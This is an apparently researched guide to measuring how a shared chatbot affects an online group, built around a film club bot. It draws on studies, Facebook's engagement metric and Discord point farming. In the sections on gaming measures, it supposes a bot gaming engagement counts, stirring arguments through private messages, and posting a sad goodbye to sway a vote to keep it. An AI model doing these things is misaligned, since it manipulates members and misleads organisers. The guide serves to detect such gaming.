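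Among 2,192 participants, those who knew gave about half a token less on average. The difference came from people giving to a bot, which they considered less deserving. People giving to another person didn't detectably give less.

A second experiment, with 1,985 participants, found a small effect on how people treated each other. Participants gave a token to 68% of people who had helped a person and 63% of those who had helped a bot. They were also more forgiving of someone who had refused to help a bot. If Mara patiently answers Juno's questions, other members may give her slightly less credit than if she had answered Tomas. The film club shows everyone's name, so it is closer to this experiment than to the shared pot.

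### Comparing members' messages before and after

With results this varied, the film club's organiser can't predict which habits will change and has to check. Most group chats keep their history, so even a host whose bot arrived months ago can often do this:

1. Choose two ordinary months from before the bot joined. The difference between them shows how much the group varies without it.
2. Keep only messages that members wrote to each other, and leave out anything to or from the bot.
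3. Record each message's length, and whether it is friendly, thanks someone or corrects someone.
4. Decide how large a change will lead to action before looking at any later messages.
5. Repeat the count each month, using members who were active both before and after the bot arrived.

The last step matters because a group's behavior can change when people join or leave. If Tomas corrects everybody and then leaves, corrections will fall even though nobody else behaves differently. Oda and colleagues therefore compared each person's posts with that person's earlier posts. For measures of tone and wording, they also required at least 50 words from before and after the award, which left 545 of their 2,442 observations. A small club may have too few words per person and need to pool them.

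Oda and colleagues measured tone by counting words from a list. In a film club, this method would score "the killer was terrifying" as negative, though it may be high praise. Instead, two members could read the messages with the dates hidden and compare their judgements. The organiser should tell the club about the count first, and shouldn't paste members' messages into a chatbot to save time.

Suppose that the same members write 200 messages to each other every month and that Juno joins at the start of month 3. The organiser skips that month because of the novelty. All the numbers are invented:

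| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 21 | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Friendly messages | 92 | 84 | 95 | 99 |
| Messages with thanks | 24 | 28 | 25 | 22 |
| Corrections | 18 | 22 | 7 | 9 |

The organiser had decided to act if, for two months in a row, thanks or corrections fell below half their earlier average, or length or friendliness changed by more than a quarter. Only corrections met either condition, falling from an average of 20 to below 10 for two months.

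Chance alone could produce a fairly large change in one month. If one message in ten is normally a correction, 200 messages a month will contain about 12 to 28 corrections in 19 months out of 20. This assumes the messages are independent, but one argument can produce five corrections, so the real range is wider. Waiting for a second month makes a false alarm less likely.

The organiser then looks at how many factual mistakes members made. Before Juno, they made 25 a month, and other members corrected 20 of them. In months 4 and 5, they made 24 a month. Juno corrected 15 of these before anyone else could, and members corrected eight of the other nine. So members are still willing to correct each other, and the organiser can tell Juno to leave members' mistakes alone for a day.

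If Juno had corrected only two mistakes and members had corrected eight of the remaining 22, their share would have fallen to 36%. Making Juno wait would then do little, because members already had plenty of chances and didn't take most of them. The organiser could ask them why. Some may have grown used to Juno's politeness, and others may never have liked being corrected.

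## Telling cohesion from dependence on the bot

Members who leave mistakes for Juno to correct may still be willing to correct each other, or they may have lost the habit, and a count of messages looks the same either way. Suppose that two film clubs have identical dashboards. Each has 600 messages a month, and 27 of the 30 members who were active last month are active again. One club has strong cohesion, meaning that members have strong ties to one another and to the group. The other has become dependent on its bot, so it would function worse without Juno than it did before Juno came. The clubs should differ in ways that the dashboard doesn't record:

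| | Close club | Dependent club |
|---|---|---|
| Members' contact with one another | They reply to each other, and some also talk privately | Most of their messages are to Juno |
| Newcomers | Get to know several members in the first month | Get to know Juno |
| Offline meetings | Members arrange them and turn up | Few happen unless Juno suggests a date and reminds everyone |
| A week without the bot | Members start conversations themselves | The channel goes quiet |

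The organiser can check the first three rows while Juno is running, though a club that has never met offline will learn nothing from the third. The last row matters most, because members who talk to each other every day may still rely on Juno to start every conversation.

A club can also be both close and dependent. Suppose Tomas used to write the weekly quiz and Juno took it over. Members have since made friends through the quiz, but Tomas has lost interest in writing it. If Juno were removed, members would still be closer than they were before it took over, but the club would have no quiz.

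A drop in activity isn't enough to show dependence, either. If Juno raised the club's messages from 300 a month to 600 and they fall back to 300 when it leaves, members have lost something they enjoyed but can still do everything they did before.

### Companion use and time with other people

If members see less of each other because of Juno, contact with a bot has displaced contact with people. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for this displacement among people who use companions on their own. They surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. They asked how large a part chatbots played in users' daily lives, whether users turned to them for companionship and how much users confided in them.

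People who scored higher on any of these measures at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues combined these two links in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an association between two things runs through a third. The method multiplies the links:

association through in-person time = (chatbot use → in-person time) × (in-person time → well-being)

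For the part that chatbots played in daily life, the product of the two links is about −0.17 × 0.14, or −0.02. The first link, −0.17, means that someone whose use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people. That link was −0.14 for companionship and −0.15 for confiding, and the product was again about −0.02. A difference of that size would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 49th percentile for well-being.

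Zhang and colleagues conclude that less in-person contact mainly explains why heavier users had lower well-being. Their estimates don't support "mainly", because the part of the association not explained by in-person time was −0.05 or −0.06, more than twice as large as the part that was. The larger part wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero, but it could still be real.

The study also measured in-person contact only once, in the same survey as the later measure of chatbot use. Someone who moved to a new city, saw fewer friends and then turned to Character.AI would produce the same pattern. The results are consistent with companions displacing in-person contact but can't show that they did.

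A shared bot could do either less or more harm than a private one. When Mara talks to Juno, other members can join in. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing companions that take part alongside partners, families or friends and help them talk to each other, though they didn't test one. They also point out that when a person gives friends less time, the friends lose contact too. A survey of Juno's users would not measure the contact Tomas lost.

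The result may hold for individual members but not for the club. The members who talk to Juno most might come to the fewest screenings, even though everyone comes more often than before because Juno posts reminders. A host therefore needs figures for the whole group over time, as well as comparisons between members.

### Stack Overflow and Reddit after ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people could ask it questions that they would otherwise have asked each other. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) compared Stack Overflow with Reddit's programming communities, using data up to March 2023. Stack Overflow had about 12% fewer daily visits, or a million fewer people a day, than expected from traffic to other websites. The number of questions fell too. Burtch and colleagues found no detectable fall on Reddit,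 which they attribute to its "social fabric", the bonds between its users.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) also found a fall on Stack Overflow, compared with similar sites that ChatGPT should not have affected. The number of new questions kept falling, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024, according to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

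Easy questions declined fastest. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%.

Those are shares of a shrinking total. Across 30 programming languages, the number of questions ended up about 80% below its earlier trend. If Python questions fell as far, every 100 became 20, with basic questions falling from 33 to about one and advanced questions from 15 to 11. People therefore probably asked fewer hard questions too, though the drop was much smaller than for basic ones. Han and colleagues worry that beginners are losing an easy way in. In a club, a newcomer's easy question may also be how they first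 get to know a member.

An average per person can rise even as people leave. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* reports such an average when it finds a rise in answers from Stack Overflow's habitual askers. Of these askers, 7,308 had answered at least once in the year before ChatGPT's release, and only 3,413 did in the year after. Some would have stopped anyway. The average rose partly because occasional answerers stopped, while those who continued gave about as many answers as before. A host who tracks messages per active member could see the same rise while the club shrinks.

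### Whether social ties protected Reddit

Burtch and colleagues relied on earlier research that described Reddit's developer communities as more social than Stack Overflow, and didn't measure social ties themselves. They found that newer users were the most likely to leave Stack Overflow, which fits their explanation because newer users have had less time to form ties. But newer users also tend to ask simpler questions, which ChatGPT could answer.

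Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) provide a better test in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. They compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical information, such as legal advice or technical support, with 90 hobby communities over the same months. If ties between members had protected Reddit, posts in the informational communities, where strangers ask for help, should have fallen relative to those in the hobby communities. Instead, they rose by 5.1% in relative terms in the first six months, and the 95% confidence interval excluded any fall larger than 3.4%.

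AI-written posts could have hidden a fall in human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki checked for this with detection software and estimated that the share of such posts had risen by only two or three percentage points more in the informational communities. That difference is probably too small to hide even the 8% fall that another study reported for Reddit advice communities.

They also repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. After ChatGPT's release, communities devoted to casual curiosity lost 18% of their posts relative to the hobby communities, but they had already been losing about 18% a year. Burtch and colleagues compared each community with itself a year earlier, which can make such a trend look like an effect of ChatGPT.

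Members want a reply from a person most in support communities, such as those for grief or addiction. These communities had been growing about 11% a year relative to hobby communities, but that relative growth stopped after ChatGPT's release. This is the opposite of what the social-ties explanation predicts, although growth in support communities had varied so much in earlier years that the change could be ordinary fluctuation.

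Other evidence also suggests that people kept asking each other for information. *Do Students Still Ask Each Other?* (Koonchanok, 2026) found no immediate fall in requests for explanations on Reddit forums about the SAT, a US university admissions test. In Pang and colleagues' survey of 217 people and interviews with 11, users said that they chose AI for convenience but still turned to communities for complex questions and ones where trust mattered. They considered sociability and reciprocity essential to a community's survival, though this belief may not match what kept them there.

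Stack Overflow's stricter posting rules could explain its decline just as well as weak social ties could, because someone who isn't sure a question is allowed may ask a chatbot instead. Social ties may still help a group, but the contrast with Reddit is poor evidence that they do, and a host shouldn't assume that a friendly club is safe.

In all these studies, the AI was outside the community. When people took a question to ChatGPT, Stack Overflow lost a post, and the decline was visible in its figures. If Mara takes a question to Juno instead of to Tomas, the club's channel still gains two messages, her question and Juno's reply. A bot inside a group can therefore hide the kind of withdrawal that was obvious on Stack Overflow.

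### When Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot went down

ClueBot NG automatically finds and undoes vandalism on Wikipedia. In the first half of 2011 it went down four times, for days or weeks at a time, and Wikipedia's volunteers had to manage without it. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) treats these outages as natural experiments.

While the bot was down, damaging edits stayed up for almost twice as long, and a smaller share of edits were reverted at the time. But other editors eventually undid the damage. In a blog post, Geiger (2013) says that people took over the bot's work but did it far more slowly.

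A host who looked only at the outages would have seen damage that nobody was repairing. Anyone running a similar test should keep following posts from the outages after the bot comes back, because members may deal with them late.

The outages show that the bot was useful but that Wikipedia's volunteers could still do the work without it. They don't show whether the volunteers had become dependent on it, meaning slower than they were before it existed. Wikipedia also had many volunteers and other software to fall back on, whereas a club of forty may have only Tomas. A conversation also needs at least two people who want to have it, unlike undoing vandalism, which one person can do at any time.

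### Running a withdrawal test

A host can do on purpose what happened to Wikipedia by accident. A withdrawal test means switching the bot off for a set period to see what the group does without it. For the film club, it might go like this:

1. Count what members did in a month before Juno joined and in the latest month with it. Useful measures are the share of members' posts that another member answers, the number of members who have a reciprocated exchange, how many newcomers get their first answer from a member, and attendance at screenings.
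2. Replace Juno's practical jobs. Pin the screening times to the channel, and leave any spam filter running.
3. Tell members that Juno will be away for four weeks at some point in the next two months, and why. If they know the exact date, they may make a special effort to post.
4. Switch Juno off for four weeks that don't include a holiday or a festival. Don't start any new activities.
5. Switch it back on and keep counting for two more weeks, including late answers to posts from the test.

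If anyone confides in Juno, the organiser should tell everybody the exact dates, even though the result will be less natural, because Replika's users grieved when their companions changed. The organiser should also write the notice, because a sad goodbye from Juno could turn members against the test before it starts.

Four weeks is a judgement, not a finding. In a club that holds weekly screenings, it gives members several chances to notice that nobody has started the discussion and to do it themselves. These invented figures show why one week might be too short:

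| Share of members' posts that another member answers | Club A | Club B |
|---|---|---|
| Month before Juno | 60% | 60% |
| Latest month with Juno | 40% | 40% |
| First two weeks without Juno | 42% | 42% |
| Last two weeks without Juno | 58% | 42% |

In Club A, members had been leaving posts for Juno to answer, and they began answering again once they realised that nobody else would. In Club B, members still hadn't started answering again after a month. Club B is dependent by this measure because its members answer each other less than they did before Juno came.

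Small numbers make such results uncertain. With 50 posts a fortnight and a true rate of 60%, members would answer between about 46% and 74% of posts in 19 fortnights out of 20. A rate of 42% in one fortnight is only just outside that range, but the same rate across 100 posts over the whole test would be much harder to explain by chance. The organiser should also check the number of posts, since answering 60% of only ten posts wouldn't be a recovery.

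The replacements in the second step help show whether the group has lost a useful tool or its own capacity. If members complain that they can't find the screening times and stop once somebody pins the times, they missed a tool. If they have everything they need and still don't answer each other, the problem is in the group.

If the channel stays quiet, a member can spend another two weeks posting the kind of question that Juno used to ask every Monday. If people respond and talk to each other, the club needs someone to start conversations, and members could take turns. If nobody responds, members may have lost interest in one another or in films.

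The comparison with the month before Juno becomes less reliable as time passes. A club that got Juno two years ago may have since lost its liveliest members for unrelated reasons, and would then look dependent even if Juno had no effect. Comparable groups without a bot would show how much of the drop in members' contact to expect without Juno. A host with no records from before the bot can still see whether members' contact recovers during the four weeks.

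### When dependence is acceptable

Every group relies on something, such as a treasurer or a free room. On Wikipedia, a bot undoes vandalism faster than volunteers can and leaves them time to write articles, so few people would ask them to undo it all by hand just to stay in practice.

Dependence can even bring people closer. Suppose half of a club's members speak Portuguese and half speak English, and they used to get by in clumsy English. A translation bot lets them talk far more, but the Portuguese speakers get out of practice with English. If the bot disappeared, the two halves would talk less than they did before it came. They might still reasonably prefer to keep it, because they know each other much better than they would have without it.

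That club could probably find another translator within a day. A companion that has built up two years of running jokes with members would be much harder to replace, and vendors can withdraw one at short notice, as users of Doubao's and Qwen's characters learned. A host should be more willing to depend on a bot for work that another could easily take over than for keeping members in contact with each other, which is much of the reason for having a club.

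Members can better judge whether their reliance on the bot is acceptable after a withdrawal test, because they have just spent a month without it. Anthropic's standard for Claude, that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, can work for a group as long as members who ignore the bot also get a say. If the film club votes to bring Juno back, it could still ask Tomas to write the quiz once a month so that a member still knows how to do it.

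## Choosing measures that are hard to game

Members might vote to bring Juno back because the club is better with it, or because Juno spent its last evening telling everyone how much it would miss them. The organiser would see the same result either way. Most measures of a group have this weakness, and it matters more once somebody has a reason to raise the number.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control things. The usual short form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. In the film club they might look like this:

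- Regressional: the highest score is partly luck. Juno's vendor tries 20 opening questions and keeps the one that got the most replies, but some of those replies came because it was a rainy Sunday.
- Extremal: a pattern that holds in the normal range fails outside it. Clubs with 300 messages a month may be friendlier than clubs with 100, but a club with 5,000 may be having an argument.
- Causal: raising the measure doesn't raise whatever used to produce it. Friends send each other a lot of messages, but getting two people to send messages doesn't make them friends.
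- Adversarial: someone with a different goal exploits the measure. If the organiser gives a free ticket to whoever posts most, somebody will post "good morning" forty times.

Luck affects every imperfect measure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, a measure equals the goal plus noise, and the noise follows a bell curve. If luck varies as much as real quality across the 20 questions, a question that got ten more replies than average was probably only about five replies better than average.

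El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which increasing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ enormously. Message counts probably differ this much from conversation quality fairly often. On most evenings, a few more messages mean a slightly better conversation, but one bitter argument can produce 300 messages. A bot trained on the busiest evenings could therefore learn to start arguments.

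### Who can game a group's measure

A model can learn to game a measure without anyone intending it. If training rewards replies that lead to more messages, such replies become more common, regardless of why they have that effect. Meta's version 12 had this problem when its replies scored better with the reward model but reduced activity among real users.

A vendor can also define a measure in a flattering way, such as counting a club as active when one member talks to Juno. A host who has promised a school or a committee that the bot will help can raise the count by asking friends to post. Members may join in if a higher count earns them something. On a large platform, outsiders can also profit from a measure, as Facebook found.

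### Facebook's target for meaningful groups

Zuckerberg (2017) wrote in a public letter that more than 100 million people belonged to "very meaningful" groups on Facebook. By June 2017, the company wanted to raise that number from 130 million to over a billion by 2022. According to *Facebook wants to nudge you into 'meaningful' online groups* (Ortutay and Liedtke, 2017), the company counted a group as meaningful when someone spent at least 30 minutes a week in it. Refinery29 (2017) reported that Facebook also looked at how members connected. Membership of meaningful groups had grown by 50% in six months, after Facebook changed its algorithms to recommend more of them.

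The 30-minute rule counts the film club as meaningful to Mara on the Thursday when she talked only to Juno, and it would have counted half an hour of insults the same way.

By 2016, Facebook had reason to worry about growing groups through recommendations. An internal presentation that year found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups, and said that Facebook's own recommendation tools led to 64% of all joins to extremist groups. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reported these findings from internal documents.

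In 2019, Facebook redesigned its app around groups. By August 2020, its data scientists had judged that about 70 of the 100 most active US groups on politics and related issues were unfit to recommend because of problems such as hate, misinformation and harassment. *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued 'Groups,' Now Plans Overhaul* (Horwitz, 2021) reports that very active administrators could send thousands of invitations a day. Facebook also put previews of a group's posts in the feeds of people who hadn't yet joined. The data scientists found that one large group, supposedly run by Donald Trump's fans, was actually run by "financially motivated Albanians" who sent readers to fake news stories.

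Those 100 groups were the most active in a contentious category during an election year, so they are weak evidence about typical groups. Facebook's researchers also found hobby groups that brought people from different backgrounds together constructively. The documents don't show how much of the trouble came from the 2017 target, but they do show that Facebook's own data scientists considered most of its busiest political groups unfit to recommend, which is a good reason not to rank groups by activity.

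After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook permanently stopped recommending political and health groups and said it wouldn't promote any group in its first 21 days. It also kept a daily limit on invitations it had introduced before the election. These changes might not stop a determined group, since one called "Stop the Steal" had gained 361,000 members in under 24 hours without any promotion from Facebook's algorithms.

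### Points for meaningful interactions

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its main feed to give priority to those that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people" (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but to get more out of it. According to internal documents, Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017.

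Facebook's staff had just over a month to decide what each interaction was worth. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries, who cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the resulting weights from an internal note:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
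| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that Facebook gave 30 points for a reply to an event. Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five different words or symbols. It could then multiply the total by 0.5 for interactions between members of the same group, or by 0.3 for those between strangers.

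Suppose Mara posts about a film that helped her through a bad year, and all 39 other members like the post. It earns 39 × 1 × 0.5 = 19.5 points. If Mara and Tomas then trade ten comments calling each other idiots, the comments earn 10 × 30 × 0.5 = 150 points. The quarrel earns more than seven times as many points as the post because what people write doesn't affect the score.

By November 2018, a Facebook researcher had found that posts with more negative comments also got more clicks, first for links to BuzzFeed and then for links to 13 other popular publishers and websites. Political parties in several countries complained that the change rewarded attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. The party had an interest in blaming Facebook for its own negative posts, but Facebook's data scientists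 reached a similar conclusion about public posts on politics and news. They found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshares.

The change did some good. Users found content from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy than content from distant ones, and more people used Facebook daily. The number reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5% compared with users who didn't get the new ranking. But *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 2018 survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. Zuckerberg had presented the change as a way to improve well-being, and for that goal the result looks like El-Mhamdi and Hoang's weak form. The effect on political debate may have been an example of their strong form.

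Facebook repeatedly adjusted the formula. In spring 2020, it gave political and health posts less credit for how far reshares were likely to spread them. Later that year, it planned to stop counting single-character comments and to cut the "angry" reaction, already down from 5 points to 1.5, to zero.

Facebook judged the fixes by the same measure they were meant to correct. When Anna Stepanov, who led the work on false and divisive content, proposed extending the spring change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to testing it. But by her account he said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI was the company's name for the points. A leaked Facebook note on a similar plan for countries at risk of violence also listed MSI among the growth figures to check.

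### Points for posting on Discord

Discord members have themselves gamed activity counts. Levelling bots award points for activity, and members with enough points get a higher rank. According to Streamers Playbook, the popular bot MEE6 usually gives 15 to 25 points for a message, but only if at least 60 seconds have passed since the member last earned any.

During the boom in NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, many projects gave high-ranking members of their Discord servers a place on a whitelist of people who could buy early. A place could be worth tens of thousands of dollars. BitPinas' *Four Crazy Things People Do to Get Whitelisted on NFT Projects* describes members sending thousands of messages such as "Have you eaten yet?" and "GM, GN!" (good morning, good night). Others paid someone to chat for them. yyctrader's *Scramble for Spots on Lucrative NFT Whitelists Sparks Grind-to-Earn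 Trend* reports over 1,000 job postings on the freelancing site UpWork, offering $3 to $5 an hour.

An hour of hired chat, at one message a minute, earns points for at most 60 messages, so each point-earning message costs 5 to 8 cents. Software is cheaper. Ecosyste.ms' *Spambot* page lists a free script whose stated main purpose is to gain levels on bots such as MEE6. The browser extension AnsyBot offered 100 free AI-generated replies, written to fit the conversation so that they would look human. A host could easily mistake these replies for members replying to one another.

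Some server owners also faked activity by hiring people to chat, so that newcomers would find a lively community. BitPinas' *NFT Enthusiast’s Thoughts on NFT Discord Whitelist Grinders* warns that members may stop interacting once the hired chatters leave, a risk that a club also takes with a very talkative bot.

Communities have tried several defences against gaming. CODZ tells members on its *Activity Ranks* page that it will never publish its exact point values. MetaGame, which had trouble with one-word posts, based points on other members' reactions, though friends can react to each other's posts with one click. RSNC's *Anti-Spam & Quality* describes a bot that scores each message's quality before giving a reward, but a language model could write messages to suit that score. Discord prohibits manipulating engagement metrics.

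These sources are mostly trade press and product pages, so they show that farming happened and roughly what it cost, but not how many members did it. The rewards were also unusually large. In a film club where the only reward is a coloured name, most people won't bother farming. Juno might still learn to raise the message count, because a model's training can reward it for messages even if members get nothing for them.

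### What each measure costs to fake

The cheapest method depends on who is doing the faking. This table assumes that a host, a vendor or the bot wants to make the film club look better than it is:

| Measure | Cheapest way to fake it | What that costs | Worth using? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Juno posts more often | Almost nothing, or 5 to 8 cents each from hired people | Only to spot sudden changes |
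| Active members | Juno tags everyone, and an emoji counts as activity | One message, and perhaps some muted channels | Only if members must write to each other |
| Replies received | Juno answers every post | The computing cost of each reply | Only for replies from members |
| Reciprocated exchanges | Juno asks pairs of members to greet each other | One prompt per pair | Yes, without the prompted ones |
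| Newcomers answered by a person who later return | The host gets friends to join, answers them and has them post again | Two favours from each friend, a month apart | Yes, if enough people join |
| Attendance at events | The host provides free pizza | The pizza, and everyone's evening | Yes, if the club meets |
| Anonymous surveys | The host picks a favourable question or asks only Juno's fans | A few minutes | Yes, to check the counts |
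| Votes to keep the bot | Juno posts a sad goodbye before the vote | One message | To make the decision, but not to measure the club |
| Activity during withdrawal | The host asks friends to post while Juno is off | Several weeks of their effort | Yes, as the final check |

The measures that are hardest to fake require people to give up time over several weeks. Attendance is a good one, because even someone who comes only for the food is in a room with other members. But the organiser has to count the people who turn up, since people can promise to attend with one click.

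The organiser learns even less from members keeping Juno by default than from a vote. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on a setting that hides the number of likes on a post. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, whereas 35% left it on when it was already on. Members who leave Juno running may likewise have never opened the settings.

Activity during withdrawal can mislead in the opposite direction. A vendor might compare the last month with Juno to the month after the host switched it off, and present the fall as proof of Juno's value. That comparison makes the bot look better the more members have come to depend on it. The right baseline is the month before Juno arrived.

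### A daily question that triples the messages

Some Discord communities already use bots to post discussion prompts on a schedule, according to *A Party That Never Stops* (2025). Suppose the film club's members write 300 messages a month and have 40 reciprocated exchanges. Juno then starts posting a question every morning, such as which film everyone would take to a desert island, and an average of 19 members answer each one. Over 30 days, this adds 30 questions and 570 answers, which brings the monthly total to 900 messages.

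It still has 40 reciprocated exchanges, because members answer Juno and then leave. The question may be worth keeping anyway, because members learn something about each other's tastes.

Suppose the vendor then makes reciprocated exchanges the target. Juno also starts picking two members each day and writing, "Mara and Tomas, say hello to each other!" Mara writes "hi Tomas", Tomas replies "hi Mara", and the club has another reciprocated exchange, with no bot message between the two greetings.

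| In a 30-day month | Before | With the daily question | With greetings as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 300 | 900 | 990 |
| Reciprocated exchanges | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Exchanges that Juno didn't prompt | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Reciprocated exchanges have risen by 75%. Forty members make 780 possible pairs, so Juno could introduce a new pair every day for over two years without repeating one.

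The organiser can leave out exchanges that begin within an hour of Juno naming either member, but Juno could then prompt them in private messages. A minimum length doesn't help much, because "hello Tomas, how are you" would meet Facebook's five-word standard. Juno could also privately tell Tomas that Mara called his favourite film boring, which might start a long, wordy argument that nothing in the channel would connect to the bot. There is no evidence that a companion has done this, but it would be an effective way to raise the score, and Facebook's experience suggests that a formula based on comments can reward hostility.

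A better check is whether the pair talk again the following month without a prompt, because this doesn't penalise useful introductions. If Juno tells Priya that Tomas loves the same director and they are still talking in May, Juno has helped, even though it used much the same method to prompt the pointless greetings.

### How well measures of success agree

If measures of success rose and fell together, a host could use any one of them. *Are All Successful Communities Alike?* tested whether they do, using Reddit communities created in 2014 that gained a minimum number of members within three months. The researchers varied that minimum from 10 to 100 and compared how each measure ranked the communities. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rank the communities in the same order, and 0 means that the order on one doesn't help predict the order on the other.

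The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.86. The highest was between growth in the number of people commenting and the average number of comments, which is unsurprising, since each new commenter adds at least one comment. The lowest was between the number of comments and long-term survival, and no other measure had a correlation with survival above 0.5.

Two communities show how far growth and retention can differ. On r/millionairemakers, people comment to enter a monthly draw, and everyone is encouraged to send the winner a dollar. It attracts many commenters, but few come back. StoryBattles, where members write stories about a picture, grew slowly, but its members kept returning.

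Part of the disagreement comes from the researchers defining survival as the share of two years' activity that fell in the last three months. A steady community would score 12.5%, while one with a huge launch and a healthy following afterwards would score much lower. The number of comments had a correlation of 0.75 with retention, so it has some value as a measure when nobody is trying to raise it. As far as we know, nobody was optimising these communities for any of the researchers' measures, and Goodhart's law predicts that the measures would agree less if someone were.

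### What platforms learned from other signals

Large platforms have looked for measures that are more informative than engagement. Cunningham and colleagues summarise a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven major platforms. They found strong evidence that ranking posts by predicted engagement brings users back, but concluded that adding other signals can bring back more users. Much of the supporting data is private, and it comes from feeds rather than group chats.

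One kind of signal is the quality of a post, judged separately from how people respond to it. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw something similar when it demoted trashy videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than for users without the change. A host who tests a calmer Juno for three weeks could therefore give up on it too early.

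Platforms also ask users about particular posts, for example whether one was worth their time. They show the question to a random sample, so the answers don't come mainly from the users who click the most. In a 15-day test on political content, Facebook reduced views of misinformation by 12% by including predicted answers to that question in its ranking.

Surveys have problems of their own. People rarely give less than 4 out of 5, and "worth your time" is a low standard. A company can also try different wordings until it finds an innocent-sounding question that supports what it already wanted to do. Because most users never see the survey, platforms train models to predict what they would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between the predictions and real answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. A vendor that trains Juno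 on predicted satisfaction may therefore be training it on something quite different from satisfaction.

Changes in ranking hardly affect people's answers to questions about life in general. Effects on measures such as well-being are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. With forty answers, chance alone typically moves an average by about 0.16 standard deviations, so the film club could not detect an effect that small. The organiser would have a better chance with a more specific question, and could ask five randomly chosen members each week how their last conversation with another member went.

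The workshop also found that posts tend to be better when different kinds of people respond to them. Facebook's researchers saw less bullying in comments that people across the political spectrum engaged with. A club could use the same idea by counting how many different people each member talks to. Two friends who chat all day can't raise that count by themselves.

### A small set for the film club

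No measure in the table is safe alone, but a host who tracks all nine will always find one that went up. These four would be enough for the film club:

1. The number of members who had a reciprocated exchange that Juno didn't prompt.
2. The share of newcomers who got an answer from a person and posted again the next month.
3. An anonymous survey twice a year.
4. The share of members' posts that another member answers while Juno is switched off.

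The first measure uses the exchanges already in the club's target but leaves out the greetings. It also counts people, so Mara and Tomas add two to the total whether they talk once or all month. This avoids a problem Facebook had, where someone who interacted with 1,500 posts had far more influence on its algorithms than someone who interacted with 15. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the feed's integrity team, proposed reducing the influence of very active users. Zuckerberg approved the idea but cut its weighting by 80%, according to Horwitz and Seetharaman. A club of forty can simply count each person once. If the vendor allows it, the organiser should also turn off Juno's private messages, so that any prompts are visible.

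The newcomer rate is useful because a group of old friends can keep the first number high while ignoring everyone else. If only three people join each month, though, one person changes the rate by 33 percentage points, so the organiser should combine six months of data. The survey can show whether members enjoyed their exchanges, which a count can't. It can use the three community statements from the Reddit study of moderation bots, plus a question about members' last conversation with each other. The organiser should choose the wording before seeing any results, and send the survey to everyone without Juno's help.

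The fourth measure is the one that nobody should use to tune Juno. Juno is off during the measurement, so it can't affect the result by answering posts or prompting anybody then, but tuning Juno to improve the result would undo that protection. The organiser shouldn't put the figure in Juno's instructions, send it to the vendor or discuss it in a channel that Juno reads. The organiser also shouldn't try ten versions of Juno and keep the one with the best result, because that is another form of tuning, and the best version's score would be partly luck. It is better to use the figure once or twice a year for a single decision, such as whether to keep Juno or give it less to do.

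The organiser also needs to decide in advance what to do if the measures disagree. Suppose the first three have risen, but members answer only 42% of one another's posts while Juno is off, compared with 60% before it came. The organiser should then go by the reply rate and give Juno less to do, even if the other three measures fall. Keeping Juno as it is because most of the measures rose would be much like what Facebook did when it made its fixes depend on their effect on MSI.

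## Testing the bot on whole groups

If the film club's reply rate falls from 60% to 42%, the organiser can't tell from that alone whether Juno caused the fall. Tomas may have started a new job, or members may have tired of films. To find out what effect Juno has, someone has to choose at random which of several similar groups get it, then compare them with the groups that don't.

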